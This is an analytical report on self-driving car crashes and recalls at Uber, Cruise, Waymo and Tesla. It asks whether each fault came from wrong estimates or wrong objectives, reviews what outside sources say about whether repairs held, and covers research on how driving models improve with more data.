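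More training examples of people pushing bicycles at night might still have helped Uber's software recognise the woman early and keep the correct label. The old rules could then have predicted her crossing from her speed. This is an inference, and it assumes that the software mislabelled her for lack of examples. The NTSB's explanation was that the design made no allowance for jaywalking, which suggests that more examples alone might not have been enough.

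Uber made several changes before it resumed testing in December 2018. The software now kept an object's history when its label changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber also replayed the crash in simulation with its September 2018 software. By Uber's account, this version labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted her path and braked in time to avoid her. But the new version included other changes too, so the simulation doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better rules and how much from better recognition.

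The one-second wait was a separate fault, an unsuitable fallback that applied even in real emergencies. Uber's software would have waited even if it had perceived the scene perfectly 1.2 seconds before impact. Its rule against braking hard just to soften an impact is closer to a misspecified objective, because it treats hitting someone at 20 mph as no better than hitting them at 39. More data would not have changed either rule. Uber later removed the wait in stages, allowed hard braking to soften a crash, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on while its own software drove.

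Uber reported no increase in false alarms after these changes. But it was testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, so this is weak evidence about false alarms at 45 mph. Uber also went back to two operators per car.

The previous section suggested an objective that makes the car slow down in unfamiliar scenes, which might also have saved the woman. The software kept changing her label for more than four seconds, a good sign that it couldn't classify her reliably. According to the log, the car slowed before the emergency only for a right turn it had already planned.

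### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

After its crash, Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to examine its dealings with regulators, and an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to find the technical causes. Cruise released both reports, with large parts of Exponent's blacked out (Cruise, 2024). Exponent is known for working with defendants, according to the blog of an internet law centre at Stanford University (Stanford CIS, 2024). The most useful independent analysis is *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024). Koopman, of Carnegie Mellon University, combined the two reports' timelines and disputed some of their conclusions, but he had no other evidence, so any error in Cruise's data would affect his analysis too.

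The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver had been waiting side by side at a red light, with the Cruise car on the right. After the light turned green, a woman walked into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her into the Cruise car's lane, and its driver fled. In the following table, negative times are seconds before the Cruise car hit her:

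| Seconds | What happened | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | 15.0 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
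| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car stops on top of her | 0 mph |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet further on | 0 mph |

### Was the first impact unforeseeable?

Cruise's car had warnings well before the pedestrian landed in front of it, although hardly anyone would have predicted the whole sequence. Koopman cites Cruise employees who called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", and the company wrote publicly that its car "unavoidably struck her".

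The first was that she was in the crosswalk. The car more than doubled its speed during the 2.6 seconds she spent in its lane, because its learned model predicted that she would be gone by the time the car arrived. Koopman argues that this may have broken a California rule requiring drivers to slow down or take other necessary care as they approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

The model correctly predicted that the pedestrian would leave the lane in time, so a better prediction would not have stopped the car from accelerating. The fault seems to be in the objective, which gave too little weight to approaching a person slowly, although Cruise has not published its weights.

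That weight could have made a large difference. If the car had held 13.5 mph, its speed when she left its lane, it would have been about 13 metres away when she landed, instead of 6.6. Even if it had then taken as long to react as it did, it would probably have stopped before reaching her. This is a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, and it assumes everything else happened the same way.

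The second warning came 4.8 seconds before impact, when the software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. The software checked whether either of them would enter the Cruise car's path, but not whether they might hit each other. Two seconds later, the Nissan hit her in full view of the Cruise car's cameras. The Cruise car kept its speed for about another second and then sped up slightly. Its tracking of the woman became intermittent, and it eventually braked because it detected something in the space ahead.

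Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided hitting her if it had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact. It requested braking 0.25 seconds before impact. But she landed in the lane only 0.78 seconds before impact, so the car would have had to react instantly to her landing or start reacting while the Nissan was still carrying her. Koopman is right that an immediate response would have been enough, but no system reacts in zero time.

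The Nissan's impact is a fairer starting point, as it left the car about 2.1 seconds to request braking, which is a long time for a computer. Yet Exponent concluded that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own stopping calculation, though the blacked-out pages may explain it.

Exponent's conclusion about human drivers is better supported. It estimated that they take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and then more than a second to brake, so a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman objects that Exponent sometimes compares the car with a human and sometimes with a machine. The objection is fair, because companies claim fast reactions as one of the main advantages of self-driving cars. Cruise's word "unavoidably" is therefore too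 strong. Braking later than 0.78 seconds but earlier than the car did could also have reduced her injuries, though Exponent didn't calculate by how much.

### Why the car moved again

After the impact, Cruise's collision software inferred which side of the car had been hit from the woman's tracked position just before contact. By then she was so close that the car's lidar sensors detected little of her except one raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software placed her at the side of the car and recorded a side impact, although the front bumper had hit her and the left front wheel had run over her.

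Because the car took the crash for a less severe side collision, it tried to pull over to the outermost lane, as Cruise had programmed it to do. After a frontal collision with a person, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed put. The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the spot. The car set off again about 0.05 seconds after stopping.

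The woman's feet and lower legs remained visible to a camera on the car's left side. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them. The car finally stopped because one of its rear wheels was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Koopman, citing Quinn Emanuel's report, says it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and checked before driving on.

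Exponent found no hardware failure or software malfunction that could have contributed to the Cruise crash. Koopman classifies such cases as functional insufficiency, meaning a hazard that arises because the design doesn't cover the situation, even though every component works as designed. The Tempe crash also fits the term, since Uber's system had reported no failures on that trip.

### What would have prevented the Cruise crash?

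The first impact involved a wrong estimate and, probably, a wrong objective. The software failed to predict that the Nissan would hit the woman and then lost track of her. The objective allowed the car to speed up while she was in its lane. In principle, more data could improve the prediction and tracking, because Cruise's prediction model learned from examples. But more driving might supply few useful examples. According to Quinn Emanuel's report, this was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in over five million miles. If that rate is typical, another five million miles might add one more such injury, probably not to someone who came over the roof of another car.

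Rules about speed would not need those examples. Cruise could have programmed its planner to slow down for anyone in a crosswalk, even someone about to leave the car's lane, and to brake whenever a nearby vehicle hits a person. The second rule would have given the car about two seconds to start braking. The software would still have had to recognise that the Nissan had hit someone, but detecting a sudden overlap between two tracked objects is probably easier than predicting the path of a tumbling body.

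The dragging also began with a wrong estimate. If the software had detected that the pedestrian was under the car, Cruise's existing rules would have kept the car still. With a correct map, the software would also have identified the car's position as an acceptable place to stop. Training on more recordings might help a model recognise legs beside a wheel, but Cruise had no earlier pedestrian injury to learn from, and more recordings would not let a lidar detect anything in its own blind spot.

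The fallback was also at fault because it let the car move based on one uncertain estimate. Cruise's collision software already treated anything that wasn't a motor vehicle or another large object as a possible person, so the car had enough information to follow a simple rule that it must stay still after hitting a possible person until a human has looked. Remote assistants connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, while it was still dragging the pedestrian. According to notes from Cruise's interviews, one assistant said you could "see and hear the bumps", although Quinn Emanuel couldn't verify this. A short wait would probably have prevented the dragging, as Koopman also argues, and Cruise could have introduced one without more driving data.

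Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars in November 2023. According to NHTSA, the company described the defect as pulling over after a collision when the car should have remained stationary. Cruise said the updated software would have kept the car stationary after the 2 October collision. This is the company's own claim about a crash it had already studied in detail, so it is weak evidence of how the update would handle a different crash.

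## What do recent robotaxi recalls show, and did the repairs hold?

Waymo's record is a better test of repairs than Cruise's, because Waymo has filed at least eight recalls since the start of 2024 and kept operating. Some of the faults have not reappeared in a later recall. But Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses and enter closed freeway lanes after the company had reported a fix for each problem.

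A US manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA and supply a remedy. Waymo owns all its robotaxis, so a recall usually means sending them new software. In five of the eight cases, Waymo had finished the update before it filed. Waymo wrote the reports itself, and they describe what the cars did in more detail than what the engineers changed.

| Filed | Trigger | Stated defect | Remedy | Vehicles | Recurrence |
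|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Two cars hit the same towed pickup | Wrong prediction of the pickup's movement | Software | 444 | None in later recalls |
| June 2024 | A car hit a utility pole | Low damage score for the pole, and no road edge on the map | Software and map | 672 | None in later recalls |
| May 2025 | 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers | Faulty detection or response | Software | 1,212 | Possibly: two cars hit fallen utility lines |
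| December 2025 | Cars passed stopped school buses | Getting out of another vehicle's way took priority over staying stopped | Software | 3,067 | Yes |
| May 2026 | A car drove into a flooded road | Slowing for the water without stopping | Interim driving limits and map changes | 3,791 | None in later recalls |
| June 2026 | Cars entered freeway construction zones | Missing the zone, or giving other hazards priority | Software and operating changes | 3,871 | Yes |
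| November 2026 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | Entering a closed lane and driving on | None yet; no freeway driving | 4,488 | Too early to tell |
| November 2026 | A car collided after losing sight of a police officer | Poor response to hand signals | Software | 4,488 | Too early to tell |

The four recalls over the pickup, the pole, the barriers and the hand signals followed collisions. The other four came after robotaxis broke traffic laws or entered dangerous places, and Waymo reported no collisions in those cases.

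### A towed pickup, a utility pole and some chains

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that part of the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car came up behind it in that lane, wrongly predicted how the pickup would move, and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024).

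The fault was a wrong prediction, since a planner with the right one would have had no reason to drive into the pickup. The second collision also shows that when all the cars in a fleet run the same software, a second car will probably repeat the first one's mistake until the company sends out an update. Waymo began its update nine days later. No later recall involves a towed vehicle, but Waymo called this arrangement of vehicles exceptionally rare, so its cars may not have encountered another one.

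The utility pole is a harder case to classify. On 21 May 2024, a car with no passengers was pulling over in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden pole at about 8 mph, the speed given in NHTSA's *Report 30270-7794* (2024). Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to hold together for such a crash:

- The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
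- The perception system had given the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer away.

Waymo doesn't define the damage score. It presumably estimates how bad it would be to hit an object, so that the car doesn't have to brake for leaves or a plastic bag. In the earlier braking rule, this is $H$, the harm from a collision. With $F = 1$, lowering $H$ from 99 to 0.5 raises the braking threshold from 1% to 67%, so the car would keep driving even if it estimated that a collision was slightly more likely than not.

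The pole therefore had the wrong score, but that score came from the perception system, and nothing in Waymo's account suggests that engineers had set a bad weight. If the software had scored the pole correctly, the planner would presumably have avoided it, so the error was closer to a wrong estimate than a bad weight. More labelled examples of poles could plausibly correct such a score. Waymo also added hard road edges to the map near poles, which should protect the cars even where the score is still wrong.

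Koopman asked in *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024) how low scores for utility poles had got through peer review, simulation and road testing. He suspected that the car could drive down the middle of the alley without trouble, and that the fault appeared only when it pulled over into a space that looked safe on the map but had a pole in it.

Collisions with gates and chains went on for much longer. NHTSA asked Waymo about seven that happened between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo later reported nine more, the last on 11 December 2024. None caused injuries. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to either how the software detected the barrier or how it responded, without saying how often each was the cause. Waymo had been working on the problem before NHTSA asked, and it rolled out its last update between 7 November and 26 December 2024.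 The last collision happened during that rollout, so it is unclear whether that car had the new software. Waymo claimed only that the update had made such collisions much less likely.

Two later crashes in Atlanta look similar. In November 2025, a car slowed and moved left for a fallen utility line hanging in its lane, then drove into it, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-13256* (2025). In April 2026, shortly before midnight, another car drove straight at 32 mph into a line hanging across the road, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-14943* (2026). A hanging line is thin and crosses the lane much as a chain does, so the same weakness may have caused these crashes. Neither report establishes this, and a repair for chains may never have covered utility lines.

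### Why Waymo's cars drove past school buses

Waymo designed its cars to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. This reasonable aim can conflict with the duty to stay stopped while a school bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm.

A simple calculation shows how the conflict can go wrong. Let $r$ be the estimated probability that the stopped car is blocking the bus, $B$ the penalty for blocking it and $V$ the penalty for driving past it. The car sets off when

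$$rB > V$$

With $B = 10$ and $V = 4$, the car sets off when $r$ exceeds 40%. If an update to the prediction software raises $r$ from 10% to 60%, the car starts driving past school buses even though neither penalty has changed. These numbers are invented, and Waymo hasn't published the rule its planner used.

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a release on 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that release, cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on because the software classified them as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The feature for getting out of the way had existed for some time without causing this problem.

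A correct estimate would have kept the cars stopped. But the objective was also wrong, because blocking a bus is never a good enough reason to pass its stop arm while children may be crossing. Waymo's repair addressed the objective, so the new software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus.

Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September 2025. NHTSA opened *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a preliminary evaluation, on 17 October after media reports. According to NHTSA's letter to Waymo, the car in the incident that prompted the evaluation came out of a side street, passed in front of a stopped bus near children getting off, and turned left around it. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month and updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked 12 citations and no collisions to the fault.

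### Did the school bus repair hold?

Cars kept passing school buses after the update. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary facts about the best documented case. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

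The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car passed while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car, and nobody crashed.

This failure differed from the one Waymo's recall addressed. The car stopped and requested help, and according to the NTSB's facts, it moved because a human assistant gave it a wrong answer, not because its software calculated that it was in the way. Retraining might have raised the software's confidence enough that it didn't request help. A rule could also have kept the car stopped for as long as its own cameras detected an extended stop arm, regardless of the assistant's answer. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of this incident or the others in Austin, including one two days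 later involving a bus on a special-needs route.

Government Technology quotes a complaint that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended". The complaint cites a recording of a car passing a stopped bus while a student was still in the road. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman says two fixes failed, and that Waymo refused the Austin school district's request to stop driving while school buses were running. He roughly estimates that Waymo's cars break school bus laws perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. Any such comparison is difficult because Austin's bus cameras catch violations that other cities miss.

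On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the recall remedy was adequate. The agency said most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update on 17 November 2025. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March, as The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports.

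NHTSA's statement is weaker evidence against the repair than it sounds. About 57 days passed between the first known event and 17 November, when Waymo finished the update, and another 354 passed before NHTSA opened the query. If the daily rate of incidents had stayed the same, about 86% would have come after the update. If the actual share was 60%, the rate fell by about three quarters.

Waymo's statement about citations might mean that nearly all the later incidents happened by the end of March. If so, with the same 60% share, the daily rate up to then would have fallen by only about a third. Accounting for school holidays and changes in the fleet would alter both figures.

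Nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can do this calculation properly, because NHTSA marked the total number of incidents confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. The public counts also differ. The Austin district documented 19 violations, while NHTSA's summary lists eight citations from that district. NHTSA's query is not a finding that the repair failed. The agency also wants to know what caused the later incidents, which would show whether the old fault remained or cars passed buses for other reasons.

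### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway recalls are stronger evidence that a repair did not hold. On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into a planned construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken steps to give its cars better information about closures and improve how they respond to them.

On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone.

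The "and/or" covers two different faults. A car that mistakes a coned-off lane for an open one has misjudged its surroundings, and training on more recordings of cones and closure signs could help. But if a car recognises the construction zone and enters it anyway to avoid a slow truck, because its planner penalises staying behind the truck more than entering the zone, the objective is wrong and recognising cones more reliably wouldn't help. Waymo doesn't say how many of the seven cars made each mistake.

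Waymo's remedy covered both, improving the recognition of construction zones and giving them more weight against other hazards. It also made the cars slow down when they detect that they may be in one. Similar caution in uncertain scenes might have helped in Tempe. Waymo first reported the defect on 12 June, according to a letter from NHTSA (2026). It began updating the cars on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

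By autumn, cars were entering closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In another incident that month, a car tried to pass police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and drove briefly on the shoulder before they blocked it.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV said three of the cars had entered closed construction zones in Burlingame, near San Francisco, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Waymo stopped driving on freeways across the country and filed a new recall on 19 November. It was still working on a remedy and reported no collisions or injuries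 from the closed-lane incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

The counts before and after the June repair are close. Waymo's June recall lists 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and the November recall covers 11 incidents in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The June recall covered 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a driver, and the November recall covered 4,488 cars in all. Growth in the number of cars therefore can't explain why the problem came back.

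This comparison is rough because Waymo mentions other spring events that it doesn't list, and it had restricted freeway driving for part of that period. It also doesn't publish freeway miles in these reports. If its cars drove several times as far on freeways in autumn, the repair may have reduced the rate per mile a good deal. Even so, enough entries remained for a regulator to stop the service.

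### Flood water and police hand signals

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. The fault was therefore at least partly in its response to the hazard. The car may also have underestimated the depth, but Waymo doesn't say.

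That same day, Waymo began using weather restrictions and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads at places and times with a high risk of flooding. This changed the operational design domain but not how the car reacts to deep water. In a letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA (2026) noted that Waymo had supplied no final remedy and required it to amend the report.

The recall over hand signals followed a crash on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where police were directing traffic. The fullest account is in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a car-news report based on Waymo's filing. An officer signalled the car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

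The software appears to have disregarded the officer's instruction once the officer was out of the car's view. Uber's software had a related flaw in Tempe, which was that it discarded the pedestrian's history each time her label changed. In both cases, the software failed to retain information that should have kept the car from driving on.

A rule that a stop signal applies until the officer lifts it would have prevented this crash. But the rule would also need a way to end, or a car could wait indefinitely after the officer has left. A model might learn the right behaviour from recordings of drivers who keep waiting while a bus or truck blocks their view, if Waymo had enough of them. Waymo sent out its update between mid-September and 6 November, so the rollout took four months to begin and almost six to finish. The public accounts don't say whether the update added a rule or retrained a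 model.

### The child in Santa Monica

The most serious open investigation of Waymo concerns a crash that has not led to a recall. On 23 January 2026, one of the company's cars hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts, based partly on video from the school and the car.

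The girl got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign. She hurried across the road between her car and a large SUV in front of it, into the path of the Waymo car coming the other way. The Waymo, which had nobody inside, was driving at 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its front right headlight, then stopped almost immediately. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries that did not require an ambulance. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

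Waymo has claimed that a human driver would have done worse. The NTSB did not make that comparison in its preliminary account, and neither the NTSB nor NHTSA has published a conclusion about the cause.

NHTSA is investigating whether a Waymo car that struck a child near a school showed appropriate caution. *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) notes that other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles were nearby. A planner that reacts well to every child it can see may still drive too fast past places where a child could be hidden. If NHTSA concludes that 17 mph was too fast for that street at that hour, the fault would lie at least partly in how the planner weighed speed against the risk of hitting someone out of view.

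### What Tesla's reports leave out

Tesla's public record is much harder to interpret. Tesla had filed 43 robotaxi crash reports with NHTSA by autumn 2026, up from 22 in July, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026), an article the site wrote with AI and then edited. The median speed before the crash was 1 mph, and none happened on a highway. Tesla mostly runs this service on slow streets and in parking lots.

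Four of the 43 reports concern the Cybercab, which Tesla built specifically as a robotaxi. None of these crashes injured anyone. In two, another vehicle hit a stopped Cybercab. In the third, a Cybercab with a safety monitor drove into a large, water-filled pothole. In the fourth, a Cybercab carrying a passenger at 3 mph drove over a raised concrete edge, crossed a sidewalk and dropped off a kerb. The cause of the fourth crash could have been a wrong estimate of where the road was or too low a penalty for leaving it.

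Tesla filed another four reports on Cybercab prototypes with steering wheels and human test drivers. One prototype was travelling at 53 mph on a Philadelphia highway when it collided with a passenger car. Two others were in crashes that caused minor injuries. Tesla withheld the written descriptions in all four reports as confidential business information.

Without those descriptions, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can tell who caused the collision in Philadelphia, let alone whether the software misjudged the scene or chose a bad action. Outsiders also can't check whether a later crash repeats an earlier one. Tesla claims in its safety report that there were no injuries in more than 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October 2026, but this figure excludes all driving with a safety monitor or a test driver. Waymo's list of known faults is longer than Tesla's partly because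 Waymo has published more about its faults.

### Why did the faults come back?

The number of vehicles in Waymo's recalls grew tenfold, from 444 in February 2024 to 4,488 in November 2026. If each car drives as much as before, a situation that used to come up once a year now comes up about ten times. This growth explains well why faults involving floods and hand signals keep emerging, but not why the closed-lane problem returned, because the fleet hardly grew between June and November.

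Another reason is that each Waymo repair addresses a particular cause, while regulators and school districts count violations whatever their cause. The December 2025 recall concerned cars that passed a bus because their software determined that they were in the way. The car in Austin passed one because a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer, so the update could have worked as intended without preventing that violation. Freeway closures vary too. Waymo's cars have made mistakes at ramp signs in Phoenix, at cones in the Bay Area and behind a police roadblock, and software that handles one of these situations may fail in another.

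For closed lanes, though, the best explanation seems to be that the repair was incomplete. Waymo said its June update improved how cars recognized and prioritized construction zones, but cars still entered closed lanes at a similar rate in autumn. The company then stopped freeway driving before it had a remedy ready. The evidence on school buses is less clear, because the incidents after the repair may have had several causes. For gates and chains, there is too little public information to tell.

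In its six recall reports up to July 2026, Waymo never mentions retraining or new data. Most of the reports refer to a software update, and the clearest descriptions are of changes to priorities, maps and operating limits. But much of Waymo's planner is learned, so the engineers may have changed a priority by training the model on corrected examples. We can't tell from the reports how much of the repair work consisted of adding data.

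The school bus recall shows that an update can create a fault as well as remove one. Koopman argued that if the violations were new in autumn 2025, Waymo's earlier miles provided little evidence about them, because the cars had driven those miles with different software. Waymo traced the fault to a single release, which supports his argument. Retraining a model on more data also produces a new release, and the cars may then behave differently in situations that the old version handled well.

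## How much do driving models improve with more road data?

Waymo's recall reports don't say how much of each repair came from new data, but several research teams have measured what more data does for a driving model. They usually sum up the result as a scaling law, a fitted formula for how a model's error falls as its data, its size or the computation spent on training grows. A common form is

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

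$L$ is the model's error on recordings it did not train on. $N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and $D$ is the number of training examples. Researchers fit the constants $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to their results. $E$ is the error that would remain even with unlimited model size and data. Driving models are bound to have some of this error, because two good drivers in the same spot don't always do the same thing.

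More data shrinks only the last term. Ten times the data multiplies that term by $10^{-\beta}$, which cuts it by about 50% if $\beta$ is 0.3 and by about 21% if $\beta$ is 0.1. If $\beta$ is 0.1, halving the term takes about 1,000 times the data.

The total error falls by a smaller proportion. Suppose the floor contributes 0.5, the model term 0.2 and the data term 0.3. With $\beta = 0.3$, ten times the data brings the total from 1 down to 0.85, and another tenfold increase brings it to about 0.78. It cannot go below 0.7 unless the model also grows.

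### Waymo's study

Baniodeh and colleagues used 447,000 hours of human driving, covering 5.6 million miles. That is a lot for a research study, but Waymo's driverless fleet drove that far in about ten days in early 2026.

They trained 84 models with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters. They set seven compute budgets, the largest over 100 times the smallest, and within each budget they traded model size against the number of examples. The best model size grew as $C^{0.63}$ and the best number of examples as $C^{0.44}$, where $C$ is the amount of computation. A developer with ten times the computation should therefore train a model about 4.3 times as large on about 2.8 times as many examples. These exponents describe how to split a budget, not how fast the error falls, so the 0.44 is not the $\beta$ in the formula above.

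For the same amount of computation, the best driving models were about 50 times smaller than the best language models and needed far more data for their size. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is partly because most recorded driving is uneventful, so a model needs a lot of it to learn less common kinds of driving.

The error fell across the whole range, but more slowly towards the end than a pure power law would predict. A power law plus a constant fitted much better, which suggests that the error has a floor. Baniodeh and colleagues think this floor is more likely to come from the limited dataset, overlapping training examples and the basic scene descriptions given to the models than from the unpredictability of human drivers. If they are right, fresh data and richer inputs would lower it.

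Crashes could keep falling even after this kind of prediction error reaches its minimum. If half of all drivers pass a parked van at 15 mph and the other half at 20, no model can predict which speed the next driver will choose, but both may be safe.

### How the simulated car picked its path

Predicting a recording is easier than driving, so Baniodeh and colleagues also let the models drive in a simulator for 30 seconds at a time. Some of the other traffic replayed recorded movements and some reacted to the car. Every tenth of a second, the model generated $R = 128$ possible paths, and a fixed rule picked one of them:

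$$y^* = \arg\min_{y_i}\left[\frac{1}{R}\sum_j d(y_i, y_j) - w\left(g(y_i) - \frac{1}{R}\sum_j g(y_j)\right)\right]$$

Here $d$ is the average distance between two paths and $g$ is the progress a path makes along the route. The first part favours the path closest to all the others, much like a vote. The second part gives a bonus to paths that get further than average. The model does not learn the progress weight $w$, which the researchers tuned for each model until all the models were about equally assertive compared with the human drivers.

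So even in a study of how much data can help, people set part of the objective by hand, and this part has no term for collisions. Suppose the car drives on in 120 of the 128 paths and brakes for somebody at the kerb in the other eight, and the two groups lie 20 metres apart. A driving-on path is then 1.25 metres from the rest on average, and a braking path is 18.75 metres from them, so the car drives on even with $w$ at zero. More data might correct the split between the two groups, but the rule would still reject the braking paths if they were in the minority. In the earlier braking example, by contrast, a 1% risk of a collision was enough to make the car stop. Waymo used this rule for a simulation study, and its cars on the road also have the separate validation layer.

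The number of failed scenarios fell as computation increased, again as a power law plus a constant. This was encouraging, because many earlier studies had found that better predictions did not lead to better driving. But Baniodeh and colleagues counted a scenario as failed if the car collided or if it travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had, and their curve combines all three kinds of failure. If a model had 90 distance failures and 10 collisions, and only the distance failures halved, the total would drop from 100 to 55 with no improvement in safety. Collisions probably fell too, but the curve doesn't show how fast.

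The study also doesn't isolate the effect of data, since computation, model size and data all grew together. Waymo chose interesting and varied test scenarios, but they came from its own driving logs. They would include a pedestrian thrown into the car's lane by another vehicle, as in the Cruise crash, only if a Waymo car had recorded such an event. So although the study is good evidence that larger models with more data drive more like people, it provides only weak evidence about how often they would crash in very rare situations.

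### More data for the same model

In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA kept the model fixed and varied only the training data, from 16 to 8,192 hours. The model predicted the car's path for the next three seconds from a camera image, and they measured how far off the predicted final position was.

The returns diminished quickly. According to the fitted curve, improving on the 8,192-hour result by 1% would take about 4,000 more hours of driving, 3% would take about 29,000, and 5% about 273,000. On the same curve, unlimited data would reduce the error by only about 7%.

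Much of this apparent floor came from the small model. A larger network reached the same error with about 3,000 hours. In the formula, a small $N$ makes $A/N^{\alpha}$ large, and this term looks like a floor when only $D$ increases. A developer whose results have stopped improving may therefore need a bigger model before more data helps.

Forecasts from scaling curves can also be poor. Naumann and colleagues fitted curves to the results up to 2,048 hours and used them to estimate how much data would be needed to match the 8,192-hour model's error. They estimated 4,793 hours for driving in general and 2,789 for turns, so the forecast for turns was too optimistic by a factor of about three. Turns made up only 5% of the data and lane changes 3%, so an average over all driving mostly measures lane keeping, which improved faster than lane changes.

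Naumann and colleagues then let the models drive on two simulated highways with little traffic, and measured how far the car travelled before leaving the road. This distance increased with training data up to 256 hours, then levelled off at about one kilometre. Neither a larger planning network nor altered training images helped. The researchers attribute this partly to the compounding errors described earlier.

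This plateau probably reflects the limits of simple imitation more than the limits of driving data in general. The model had no memory of past images, and it trained on real images but drove using simulated ones. Waymo's models avoided this mismatch because they received positions and road layouts instead of images, and their driving kept improving.

### Random miles or chosen scenes?

*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared collecting more driving data of every kind with collecting more of what the model does badly. It used about 30,000 hours of driving from China, split into 4 million short demonstrations. The average error fell in proportion to $D^{-0.188}$, where $D$ is the amount of training data, so ten times the data cut the error by about 35%. In 100 closed-loop tests, the safety score rose quickly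 at first and then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. The score for obeying traffic rules rose unevenly, which Zheng and colleagues attributed to imitation learning having no explicit term for rules.

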